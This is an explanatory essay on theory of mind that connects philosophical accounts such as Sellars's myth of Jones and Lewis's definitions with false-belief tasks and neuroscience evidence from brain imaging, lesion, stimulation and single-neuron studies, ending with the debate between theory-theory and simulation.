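# Theory of mind in philosophy and in neuroscience: conflict and reconciliation

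## What do philosophers and neuroscientists mean by "theory of mind"?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to oneself and to other people. Psychologists test for it in young children with a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) retells the story. Maxi, a puppet, hides his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the refrigerator. The psychologists then ask the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

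Adults answer that Maxi will look in the cupboard, and they can explain that he wants the chocolate and thinks it is still where he left it. That explanation attributes a desire and a belief to him. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude (believing, wanting, doubting) toward something that a "that" clause can state. Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the cupboard, and the clause states the content of his belief. The content determines what the belief is about and what would make it accurate. Maxi's belief is inaccurate because the chocolate is in the refrigerator. Attitude and content can vary separately. Maxi's sister might hope that the chocolate is in the cupboard, while his mother has a belief with a different content.

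### A capacity, some assumptions, and the states they posit

Writers use "theory of mind" and "folk psychology" for three different things, all present in Maxi's story. The first is the capacity a child exercises in answering "the cupboard", which neuroscientists usually call mentalizing and philosophers often call mindreading. The second is the set of assumptions about minds that the child may rely on to answer, for example that people do what they think will get them what they want. The third is the mental states those assumptions posit, in this case a belief of Maxi's. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and similar states, together with the assumptions behind the practice.

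The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of these assumptions: a theory that the brain stores and uses, perhaps without the person being able to state any of it, and the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people would accept if someone put them into words.

Theory of mind is also narrower than the ability to predict what people will do. According to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, mindreading requires at least representing attitudes such as belief and desire, representing their contents, and understanding how the attitudes bear on one another. Someone who expects a driver to stop at a red light might reason that she believes it is safest to stop, wants to be safe, and will act accordingly. Or he might do none of this and simply know that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that the generalization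 is the right account of such cases. If so, a correct prediction is weak evidence that anyone has attributed a mental state, and experimenters have to take this into account when designing their tests.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out, the term "theory of mind" seems to presuppose theory-theory, the view that people understand others by applying a body of knowledge about minds. Simulation theorists study the same capacity but hold that people use their own mind as a model of the other person's. The ambiguity of "folk psychology" causes a more serious problem. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) observe that the case against the existence of beliefs starts from the premise that folk psychology is a seriously mistaken theory. That premise cannot be right if the phrase refers to an ability, such as being able to guess where Maxi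 will look, or to a mechanism that makes no claims, because neither can be true or false.

### From Sellars's myth to the false-belief test

When we say that a friend wants coffee, we may be applying a theory, though few of us think so. This idea owes most to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" appeared in 1956. Sellars attacked the view, which goes back to Descartes, that we know our own mental states directly and with certainty. To argue against it, he told a story that he described as "anthropological science fiction".

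Sellars imagines ancestors whose language covers only public objects and public behaviour. He calls this language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher who explained talk about minds as talk about how people tend to behave. These ancestors can discuss what their words mean, but they have no word for a thought. Then a genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are not talking. He explains this by supposing that people have inner episodes, a kind of silent speech, that lead up to what they say. His neighbours first apply the theory to one another, using behaviour as evidence. Later Jones trains them to apply it to themselves. When a neighbour named Dick says "I am thinking that p", Jones applauds if Dick's behaviour supports the claim and frowns if it does not. In time Dick can report his thoughts without checking his behaviour.

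None of this happened, and Sellars's argument did not require it to. According to *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, a reconstruction of the reasoning with extracts from the text, he needed only a coherent alternative to the Cartesian account. If people could come to talk about their thoughts as we do by way of a theory, then the ease with which we report our thoughts does not prove that we cannot be wrong about them. Some critics reject even this alternative. Ausonio Marras argued that the imagined community is incoherent, and Roderick Chisholm found it too implausible to take seriously because he doubted that people could discuss the meanings of their utterances without any conception of a thought. Stich and Ravenscroft draw a consequence that Sellars did not stress. Jones posits thoughts as a physicist posits molecules to explain the behaviour of gases, so the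 entire theory may be mistaken, as may any single report of a thought.

David Lewis turned the myth into a method for defining mental words. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposed to collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily responses cause one another, and to join them into one long statement, T. Some of the words in T are mental ("pain", "belief", "desire"), and we understand the rest already. Write **t** for the list of mental words, so that the statement is T[**t**]. Now replace each mental word with a variable. The result, T[**x**], describes a set of causal roles in wholly non-mental vocabulary. The definition is then

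**t** = the one and only **x** such that T[**x**],

which means that the mental words name whatever states fill those roles.

Lewis explained the procedure with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and describes what each of them did. The listeners know nothing about X beyond the story. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. Terms for mental states would work the same way. If "pain" means the state that fills a certain causal role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state fills that role, it follows logically that pain is that neural state. Lewis allowed that different neural states might fill one role in different species, or even in different people.

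Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold, so a few false ones do no harm. But if nothing comes close to filling the roles, the mental words name nothing, just as "X" names nobody if the detective has the story wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Lewis simply assumed that common sense characterizes mental states by their causes and effects. Lewis called this a testable hypothesis about the meanings of words and wrote that he had not tested it.

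Psychologists took the phrase "theory of mind" from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. By this they meant that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and inferences about them yield predictions. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four 30-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the cage, or lay behind an obstacle. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid cueing her. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box.

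Premack and Woodruff believed that Sarah had understood what the actor wanted, but they acknowledged other explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. They called the second possibility empathy, and it was a forerunner of simulation theory. To tell these explanations apart, they proposed varying the actor. If Sarah was only working out what she herself would do, her choices should be the same whoever was in the cage. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) judged that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but they found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

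A false belief makes a better test than a true one. If the chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, a child could predict where Maxi would look just by knowing where it was. Bloom and German (2000) explain that once the chocolate has moved, a correct answer suggests that the child thinks Maxi's belief, not the chocolate's actual location, causes his action. Wimmer and Perner tried two such stories on children aged three to nine. According to the abstract of their paper, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since when the four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) report that replications and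 meta-analyses confirm that children younger than four or five typically answer with the object's real location.

Psychologists still disagree about whether the younger children lack the concept of belief. The task also requires a child to follow two characters and remember two locations, as Bloom and German note, so a child who has the concept could still fail. Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, describes a narrower difficulty. Small children can play hide-and-seek, which requires them to think that the seeker does not believe they are in their hiding place, but they struggle to think that the seeker believes they are somewhere else.

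Several experiments since 2005 suggest that the ability appears much earlier. In versions without language, infants of 13 and 15 months responded as if they had tracked a false belief. Alongside these experiments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a large 2025 study, run jointly by many laboratories, that tested the simpler contrast between an agent who knows something and one who does not. The 703 adults looked ahead to where the agent would go based on what the agent knew, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. If toddlers don't use an agent's ignorance to anticipate its actions, the claim that infants understand false belief needs stronger evidence than it has.

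### Two questions about attribution

Most of the confusion about what brain research implies for beliefs and desires comes from failing to separate the question of how people attribute these states from the question of whether the states exist.

Maxi is a puppet and has no beliefs, yet the child attributes one to him, and something in the child's brain makes this possible. Adults also attribute mental states to things that have none. In a 1944 study recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes, and almost every viewer described the shapes as agents with motives. Scanning those viewers' brains could reveal a good deal about how people attribute motives, but nothing about whether the shapes had any. The same limit applies when the target is a person. Suppose a region of the cortex becomes more active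 whenever volunteers read about what a character believes. Because the activity is in the readers' brains, it is evidence about how readers attribute beliefs and leaves open whether characters, or anyone else, have them.

Evidence can also bear on whether beliefs exist without bearing on how people attribute them. Neuroscientists might trace what causes someone to reach for chocolate and find no state that does what Lewis's platitudes require of a belief. That would be evidence against the existence of beliefs as Lewis defined them. People would still attribute beliefs by whatever process they use now, much as inquisitors attributed catastrophes to witches who did not exist.

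How people attribute beliefs bears on whether beliefs exist. If people attribute beliefs without consulting a stored theory, someone who argues that beliefs belong to a false theory would have to find that theory elsewhere, perhaps in common platitudes about the mind. Anyone who denies that beliefs exist also needs a new way to describe what a child does when attributing a belief to Maxi, since the usual description is that the child forms a belief about Maxi's belief.

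### Persons and mechanisms

Philosophers distinguish two ways to describe a thinker, at the personal level and at the subpersonal level. Personal-level descriptions concern what a whole person thinks, wants and does, for example that the child expects Maxi to open the cupboard. Subpersonal descriptions concern the mechanisms inside the person, such as neural circuits or steps in information processing.

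Theory-theory exists at both levels. Lewis's platitudes belong to the personal level, because everybody knows them. But while Jones stated his theory and taught it, Stich and Ravenscroft remark that a parent today could not state the principles of any such theory. Cognitive scientists reply that the knowledge is tacit, and that mechanisms in the brain store and apply it as they do the grammar of a speaker's native language, which makes the theory subpersonal. Researchers sometimes use the same term at different levels. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Perner uses "metarepresentation" to mean a child's conscious theory of what representations are, while the psychologist Alan Leslie uses it to mean an unconscious data structure that a mechanism computes, so both could be right about the same four-year-old.

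Neuroscience instruments measure activity at the subpersonal level. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds, in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. Single-neuron recording picks up the electrical impulses of individual cells with a fine electrode. In humans, it is almost always done in patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons. Both methods can correlate a physical signal with what the person is seeing or doing, but a further argument is needed to conclude what the person believes.

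### What a belief might be

The shape of that argument depends on what it is to have a belief, and philosophers have defended at least five positions:

- Literal realism: beliefs and desires are distinct inner states that cause behaviour, as everyday explanations seem to imply.
- Eliminativism: beliefs and desires do not exist, because the theory that posits them is false.
- Interpretivism: to have a belief is to be a creature whose behaviour makes most sense to an interpreter who attributes that belief.
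- Dispositionalism: to have a belief is to tend to act, think and feel in certain ways.
- Fictionalism: talk of beliefs is useful in the way that a fiction or a metaphor is, without being literally true.

Bogdan (2015) argues in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that literal realists and eliminativists, despite their apparent opposition, both assume that folk psychology describes how the mind works inside, and that both positions fail if this assumption is false. He sees folk psychology as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. Frances Egan takes a related position in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, arguing that folk psychology puts no substantive constraint on the mind's internal organization. If she is right, neuroscientists can infer almost nothing about what they should find in a real boy's head from the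 fact that he, like Maxi, believes the chocolate is in the cupboard.

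## What happens in the brain when one person attributes a belief to another?

In the 1990s, neuroscientists began scanning people as they attributed beliefs to others. Saxe (2024) recalls that from about 2000, laboratories in different countries, using different tasks and scanners, kept finding increased activity in much the same group of regions. Three of these regions come up most often. The temporoparietal junction lies on each side of the head, above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The medial prefrontal cortex is on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. The precuneus is on the inner surface of the parietal lobes, towards the back of the head.

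A list of brain regions is hard to interpret without the comparison that produced it. Someone reading about Maxi has to recognise words, picture a kitchen, remember where the chocolate was and notice that it has moved, as well as work out what Maxi believes, and all of this takes brain activity. To isolate the activity involved in working out the belief, researchers also scan the same person reading a story that requires everything except that step, and look at the difference.

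### Stories about beliefs and stories about photographs

Finding a story that differs only in this way proved hard. Koster-Hale and Saxe, in *Functional neuroimaging of theory of mind*, describe a 1995 experiment in which researchers told participants before each story whether considering the characters' thoughts and feelings was "vital" or irrelevant. The instruction itself might have caused any difference in activity. That experiment and another from 2000 also compared stories about false beliefs with stories about people whose beliefs were true. The temporoparietal junction responded strongly to both, and some researchers concluded that it had no special role in mentalizing. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, replied that this does not follow, because readers can think about a character's true beliefs too, so a region that handles beliefs should respond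 to both kinds of story.

In their first experiment, Saxe and Kanwisher gave 25 adults short stories to read in the scanner, without asking them to think about minds. Some stories were about a false belief, and others were about a hidden physical process such as melting or rusting. In 22 of the 25 people, voxels (the small blocks of tissue into which a scan divides the brain) at the temporoparietal junction responded more to the belief stories. But the belief stories also differed from the physical ones because they contained people and required the reader to keep track of something that misrepresented the world.

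The second experiment dealt with both problems. It borrowed a control from developmental psychology, the false photograph. Suppose someone had photographed the open cupboard before Maxi's mother moved the chocolate. The photograph still shows chocolate in the cupboard, although the chocolate is now in the refrigerator. To say where the chocolate is in the photograph, a reader has to set aside its actual location, just as with Maxi's belief, but need not think about anyone's mind. The experiment went as follows:

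1. A participant read a story for ten seconds, then had four seconds to complete a sentence about it by choosing one of two words.
2. Half of the questions concerned the belief or the photograph and half concerned what had really happened, so that participants could not prepare one type of answer in advance.
3. For each voxel, the researchers estimated the average signal during belief stories and during photograph stories, and subtracted the second from the first.
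4. They then tested which differences were too large and too consistent across people to be noise.

In the 21 people who had whole-brain scans, the belief stories produced a higher signal than the photograph stories in the temporoparietal junction on both sides, the precuneus, the medial frontal cortex and part of the right temporal lobe. Greater difficulty cannot explain this, because participants were slightly slower to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6). Some participants also read descriptions of people's clothes and hair. The temporoparietal junction responded no more to these than to descriptions of objects, so reading about a person is not enough to engage it.

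Seven people took part in both experiments, so Saxe and Kanwisher located the region in each of them using the first experiment and measured its response in the second. This was a stricter test because researchers who choose a region for showing an effect, and then measure the effect in the same data, will overestimate it. The signal in the region was 1.6% above its resting level for beliefs and 0.7% above for photographs.

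A subtraction shows a difference in average signal between two conditions. The region may still be active in the control condition, as the second of these figures indicates. One can attribute the difference to mentalizing only if the conditions match in everything else that affects the region, and whether they do is open to dispute. A false photograph and a false belief both conflict with the world, but the false belief also conflicts with what another person, the reader, believes. Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, point out that nobody has shown that the photograph controls for this second conflict. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, denies that the region is specific to mentalizing.

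Subtracting the signal in one condition from the signal in another can also hide whether each signal rose or fell. During every type of story in the first experiment, the signal in the precuneus fell below its resting level, and it fell less during belief stories. Saxe and Kanwisher could not tell whether the difference was a response to the belief stories or to the melting stories, and they left the precuneus out of their further analysis. A difference in signal also does not show what a region computes, so some researchers fit explicit mathematical models to brain data instead.

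### The mentalizing network

By 2013 there were more than 400 papers on the neuroimaging of theory of mind, and Koster-Hale and Saxe find the evidence persuasive because the experiments had so little in common apart from mentalizing. Participants looked at cartoons, or at triangles that appeared to court each other. They judged whether Christopher Columbus could have worked out what an object was for. In one study they drove a taxi through a virtual London and afterwards recalled what they had been thinking, and the network was more active when they had wondered about someone's intentions. In another they only had to say whether a particular word had appeared in a story, yet stories about false beliefs still produced more activity in these regions than stories about physical representations.

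A review of this kind can leave out experiments that failed. To measure how well the results agree, Arioli and colleagues combined the published coordinates from 34 experiments, with 769 participants, that compared reasoning about beliefs with reasoning about physical or perceptual facts. The coordinates marked the points where the difference between conditions peaked. Because scans locate activity imprecisely, they treated each point as the centre of a small cloud of probability, then looked for places where clouds from different experiments overlapped more than they would if the points were scattered at random. They separately analysed 17 experiments, with 323 participants, that compared false beliefs with true ones. The table gives the number of experiments that contributed to each cluster they found.

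| Region | Beliefs compared with physical or perceptual facts (34 experiments) | False beliefs compared with true beliefs (17 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Right temporoparietal junction | 27 | no cluster |
| Left temporoparietal junction | 26 | 11 |
| Precuneus | 26 | no cluster |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 22 | 12, mostly further back |
| Right temporal lobe, towards the front | 22 | no cluster |
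| Left temporal lobe, towards the front | 17 | no cluster |

The middle column shows the usual mentalizing network. It differs from the network that Arioli and colleagues found for watching other people's actions, which includes regions associated with mirror neurons. Unpublished null results are unlikely to account for the finding, since every cluster could withstand the addition of at least ten artificial experiments with randomly placed peaks.

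The right-hand column is harder to interpret. Arioli and colleagues suggest that it reflects detecting a mismatch between one's own view and another person's, since a mismatch occurs only when the other person's belief is false. Koster-Hale and Saxe explain one such result differently. When a character's belief is true, people often predict what she will do from the facts, without representing her belief. When experimenters prevented this shortcut, activity was equally high for true and false beliefs. On either account, the difference between false and true beliefs is a poor measure of belief attribution, and the comparison with physical facts is a better one.

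The main regions are also active when people mentalize to win a game. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026), in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind*, cite a meta-analysis of 13 fMRI studies of strategic games that found consistent activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, precuneus and right temporoparietal junction.

### What damage and stimulation add

A region can be active during a task without contributing to it. Researchers test whether people need a region by studying patients who have lost it or by disrupting it temporarily in healthy volunteers. *Theory of mind neural basis* (Saxe, 2018) states that both methods have identified the same regions as the scans.

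In *The left temporo-parietal junction is necessary for representing someone else’s belief*, Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2004) tested three patients whose strokes, six to eight years earlier, had caused damage around the left temporoparietal junction. In twelve silent videos, a woman watches a man put a green object into one of two boxes, but the viewer cannot see which. She leaves, and the man swaps the boxes. When she comes back, she points to a box, and the viewer has to say where the object is. The right answer is the other box, because she does not know about the swap.

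This design removes a common explanation for failure on the usual false-belief test, that a person who knows where the chocolate is may be unable to suppress that knowledge when asked about Maxi. Here the viewers do not know where the object is until they have worked out that the woman is wrong. None of the three patients gave ten correct answers out of twelve, the score needed to be reliably better than chance. Yet they made no mistakes on control videos in which the woman pointed before she left, which required them to remember the swap but not to attribute a false belief.

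All three also failed a version of the test that used stories. Two of them had aphasia, a language disorder, and also had trouble with the control questions. The third, a 55-year-old woman called PF, answered the control questions without difficulty, including ones about where an object would be if nobody had moved it. So she could reason about a situation that was not real, as long as it was not what someone believed. PF did poorly on several tests of general mental control, such as updating working memory, but these problems probably did not cause her to fail, because she succeeded on the control trials.

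In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic stimulation, delivered by a coil against the scalp, to briefly disrupt the right temporoparietal junction shortly before or while people made moral judgements. Some cases described failed attempts to do harm, such as giving someone a harmless powder in the belief that it was poison. People judged these attempts more leniently when this region was stimulated than when a control site was, giving less weight to what the agent had believed. The experiment shows that the region affects how people use an agent's beliefs in moral judgements, but not that they need it to attribute beliefs.

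The medial prefrontal cortex looks less essential. *Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?* (Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong, 2015) cites a patient, reported by Bird and colleagues in 2004, whose theory of mind was largely intact despite extensive damage to the medial frontal lobes. One such patient is enough to refute the claim that every adult needs the region to mentalize, but the region may still normally contribute, with other regions able to compensate when it is damaged.

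Otti and colleagues showed 20 healthy adults animations of two triangles that either coaxed, mocked and surprised each other or moved at random. Participants clearly saw the first kind as intentional, but the medial prefrontal cortex was no more active during those animations than during the random ones. A statistical test favoured no difference over a difference as large as the one in the right temporal lobe. The scans are still weaker evidence than the patient, because they don't rule out a smaller difference and the comparison would miss activity that was equal during both kinds of animation.

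### Recording from single neurons

Scans cannot show whether individual cells carry information about what someone else believes. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) looked for such cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex. They recorded from 324 neurons in 15 patients who were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. Surgeons already use fine electrodes to find their target in this operation, and the researchers used them to record from the cortex on the way down. Eleven patients, with a mean age of 62, did the main task, which yielded 212 of the neurons. Most of the eleven had essential tremor, three had Parkinson's disease and one had dystonia. The other four patients did additional control tasks.

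The patients listened to stories of about eight seconds and answered a short question after each. The main stories came in four types:

- False belief: you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. Where does Tom think the jar is?
- True belief: the story begins in the same way, but after Tom leaves you open the jar and leave it where it is.
- False photograph: you photograph the jar on the table and then move it to the cupboard. Where is the jar in the picture?
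- True photograph: you photograph the jar, then open it and leave it where it is.

Jamali and colleagues then tried to decode the type of story from the neurons' activity. For each neuron, they took the firing rate during one second of the question and used 80% of the trials to find the threshold that best separated two types of story. They applied this threshold to the remaining 20% and counted how often it classified them correctly. They repeated this 200 times with different divisions of the trials, and again with the labels shuffled to estimate the accuracy expected by chance.

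Of the 212 neurons, 42 responded differently to questions about beliefs than to questions about photographs, and 49 responded differently to false beliefs than to true ones. Chance alone would produce about five in each case at the researchers' threshold. The combined activity of the 42 neurons predicted whether a question was about a belief with 83% accuracy, and that of the 49 neurons predicted whether a belief was false with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have selected the neurons and tested them as a group on the same trials.

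Two controls suggest that the activity of the 49 neurons depended on what Tom could know, and not just on changes in the world such as the jar's move. In the photograph stories, the rule that separated false from true beliefs did no better than chance at separating false from true photographs. The researchers also included stories in which Tom watches through the window as you move the jar, so he knows it has moved. The neurons' activity distinguished these stories from the false-belief stories with 77% accuracy, even though the jar moves the same way in both.

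The researchers also tested whether the same cells respond to a person's own beliefs. Nobody can hold a false belief while knowing that it is false, so they asked patients to imagine, for example, seeing a jar on a table and leaving the kitchen before it falls to the floor, and then to say where they would expect to find it. The rule that worked for other people's beliefs performed at chance on the patient's own. Of the 112 neurons in this part of the study, 30 distinguished false from true beliefs in another person and 31 did so for the patient's own imagined beliefs. Ten did both, close to the eight or so expected by chance if the two properties were independent. This overlap suggests that a cell's response to another person's belief is unrelated to its response to one's own. It gives no sign that the brain keeps two separate sets of cells, although Jamali and colleagues conclude that the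 two groups are largely distinct.

The neurons' activity also carried some information about what Tom believed. It predicted the category of the item, such as container, food or animal, with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the patient was about to say "on the table", and activity that tracks the category may reflect that answer as much as Tom's belief.

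A researcher may be able to decode information from neurons that the brain never uses. The best evidence that the brain uses this information comes from the patients' mistakes. Decoding separated false from true beliefs with 72% accuracy on trials that the patients answered correctly, but only 56% on trials that they got wrong. Average firing rates did not differ between right and wrong answers, which makes a general lapse of attention a less likely explanation. The link is still a correlation, because nobody altered the neurons' activity to see whether the answers would change.

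The recordings have other limits. The patients all had movement disorders, although those with tremor and those with Parkinson's disease performed alike. The electrodes sampled one small part of the brain, so the study cannot rule out similar cells in many other places, including the temporoparietal junction. The researchers also combined neurons recorded at different times, matching trials of the same type from different patients and analysing them as if the cells had been recorded together.

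In 2023 the team published a correction to the electrode locations. They had reconstructed the sites on a standard model of the brain and found that they were further back, further to the side and more spread out than first reported. The correction didn't change the findings about the neurons, but it weakened their connection with the scans. The sites were generally behind the part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex that is active in imaging studies of mentalizing, so the neurons were near that region or outside it. They therefore can't be assumed to be the cells that produce the medial prefrontal activity in the meta-analysis.

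### The thalamus, the cerebellum and signals below baseline

All of the regions described so far are in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and researchers found most of them by looking for increases in activity. Three papers from 2026 suggest that this approach misses part of what happens.

Lu, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Thalamocortical orchestration of human theory of mind*, studied the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with dense connections to the cortex. They showed a short animated film about a stork and a cloud to 37 healthy adults in a high-field scanner and to eight epilepsy patients with electrodes already implanted in their brains. During seven passages that prompt viewers to think about the characters' minds, activity rose in the default network, a set of cortical regions that largely overlaps with the mentalizing network. Neither the scans nor the electrode recordings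 showed a clear rise in the thalamus.

The thalamus was nevertheless involved. Lu and colleagues identified which moments of those passages produced similar patterns of activity in each region, and the results for the thalamus resembled those for the cortex. In the patients, the strength of fast activity in the cortex followed the phase of slower rhythms (about 3 to 10 cycles per second) in the thalamus, but the reverse did not hold. Where this coupling was stronger, the cortex tended to be more active, though the correlations were modest (mostly between 0.2 and 0.4).

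Lu and colleagues conclude that the thalamus regulates the cortex during mentalizing. Their data fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because they did not stimulate the thalamus, and a third structure could be driving both. They also compared the seven passages with the rest of the film, a looser control than a false-photograph condition. The study does establish that a structure can be involved in mentalizing and barely show up with the subtraction method.

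In *The Causal Contribution of the Cerebellar Hemispheres in Social Mentalizing*, Ferrari, Paternò and colleagues (2026) stimulated the cerebellum, at the back of the head beneath the cortex, while volunteers completed sentences about a cartoon face named Yoni. Some sentences concerned what Yoni thought about other characters' wishes, and others concerned where Yoni was or what he had. Stimulating the right side slowed answers to both kinds of sentence, compared with stimulating the top of the head. The right cerebellum therefore seems to support something that both tasks need, which Ferrari and colleagues suspect is language.

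Stimulation of the left cerebellum slowed only the answers about position and possession. But when the researchers directly compared the two sides on the mentalizing sentences, they found no statistically significant difference, so the paper goes beyond its evidence in concluding that mentalizing relies on the right cerebellum and not the left.

Zheltyakova and colleagues returned to the problem that Saxe and Kanwisher had met in the precuneus. They scanned 46 adults who either played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent or picked out a shape they knew to be correct. The signal in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and parts of the temporoparietal junction was higher during the game, when it rose above its resting level. They contrast this with three earlier experiments with false-belief stories, each cited for a different region, in which the signal was higher for beliefs than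 for physical events but stayed below its resting level. The signal did not always stay below rest during such stories, since it rose above rest in the temporoparietal junction in Saxe and Kanwisher's second experiment. In another task, people judged emotions or ages from photographs of eyes. The signal fell further when they judged emotions, so subtracting the age condition from the emotion condition would show less activity during mentalizing.

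"More active during mentalizing" can mean that a region's signal rises or that it falls less than in the control condition, and in some tasks the description is false. A region whose signal falls may still be involved in the task. Zheltyakova and colleagues cite a study of deception in which the signal in the left temporoparietal junction was below its resting level, while its activity became more closely linked to activity in the right temporoparietal junction.

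### Whose beliefs the evidence concerns

The researchers had programmed the opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors in advance, but the players thought they were up against one of the experimenters. They seem to have tried to outguess their opponent, since they repeated a gesture less often than chance would predict. Like Maxi, Tom and Yoni, this opponent had no beliefs, so the activity in the players' brains is evidence only about the players.

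More precise recordings would not change this. Suppose Jamali and colleagues could tell from a patient's neurons, without error, that the patient thinks Tom believes the jar is on the table. They would know the patient was right only because they wrote the story about Tom.

The recordings are more informative about the patient. They are evidence that something in the patient's brain varies with what Tom could know, and that the patient is more likely to answer correctly when this variation is clear. A literal realist may want to call it the patient's own belief about Tom, in which case neuroscientists would have found a belief in a head. An eliminativist can accept every measurement and reply that the neurons have been shown to carry information that helps produce an answer, but not to contain a belief. The trials about the patients' own beliefs do not help decide between these views, because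 those beliefs were imaginary too.

To find out whether a belief like Tom's exists as a brain state, neuroscientists would have to record the brain activity of a real person in Tom's position as he walks back to the table for the jar. They would also have to decide what a brain state must do to count as the belief that the jar is on the table.

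## Can brain data show whether people use a theory or simulation to understand others?

Knowing which neurons respond when someone thinks about Tom's beliefs does not tell us how that person worked out what Tom believes. Theory-theorists hold that people apply a body of knowledge about minds, while simulation theorists hold that people use their own minds as models. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, explains the difference with an inner tube on a spiral waterslide. To predict where the tube will land, you could apply a theory of motion, or you could send a miniature tube down a scale model and watch. The model gives an answer even if you know no physics. People don't have to build a model to simulate another mind, because they can use their own.

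### Two ways to predict where Maxi will look

Suppose a child hears the story of Maxi and his chocolate. If theory-theory is right, she reasons roughly as follows:

1. Maxi put the chocolate in the cupboard and did not see his mother move it.
2. People go on believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise, so Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the cupboard.
3. Maxi wants the chocolate.
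4. People do what they believe will get them what they want, so Maxi will look in the cupboard.

The general principles in steps 2 and 4 are the theory. Theory-theorists disagree about where it comes from. Some think children revise the theory as scientists do, while others think it belongs to an innate mechanism that matures during childhood (Bohl and van den Bos, 2012, *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*).

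The philosopher Alvin Goldman described simulation in three steps, in a 2005 passage that Gallagher quotes in *Understanding Others*. Applied to Maxi, they are:

1. The child creates pretend versions of Maxi's mental states, namely a desire for the chocolate and a belief that it is in the cupboard.
2. She feeds them into the process that she uses to make her own decisions. It produces a decision to open the cupboard, which she does not carry out.
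3. She attributes that decision to Maxi.

A child who simulates only needs to decide as she normally would, which she can do without knowing that people do what they believe will get them what they want.

The false-belief test cannot show which of the two procedures a child is using, because both can give the right answer and both can go wrong in the way that three-year-olds do. A child might answer "the refrigerator" because she lacks the principle about seeing and believing, or because she lets her own knowledge of where the chocolate is affect the pretence.

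The procedures may also overlap. Before the child can pretend to believe that the chocolate is in the cupboard, she has to work out which belief to pretend to have. She might do this by imagining that she had been outside with Maxi, or she might rely on the principle about seeing and believing, which would make her method a hybrid of theory and simulation. Simulation theorists also disagree with each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a view like Goldman's, on which the child identifies her own pretend state and projects it onto Maxi, with a radical version on which she imagines being Maxi and uses no mental concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* notes a complaint that "simulation" has become a blanket term for many distinct approaches. An experiment that refutes one of them may not count against the others.

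### What mistakes reveal

Saxe argues that people's mistakes show whether they are using a theory or a simulation. When asked to draw the path of an inner tube after it leaves a curved slide, many people draw a curve, as if the tube would keep turning. They all err in the same direction because they are applying a false theory of motion. People using a scale model would also make mistakes, but these would scatter around the right answer. So if people's mistakes about minds tend in one direction, and that direction matches what they believe about minds, they are probably using those beliefs to make their predictions.

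In a 1996 experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of two dishes. One held red and green beads, the other only yellow ones. Both saw a bead go from the red-and-green dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. Asked what colour the adult thought the bead was, the children overwhelmingly said red. None said yellow, so they were not guessing at random. Saxe attributes their answers to a false generalization, that anyone who doesn't know something gets it wrong.

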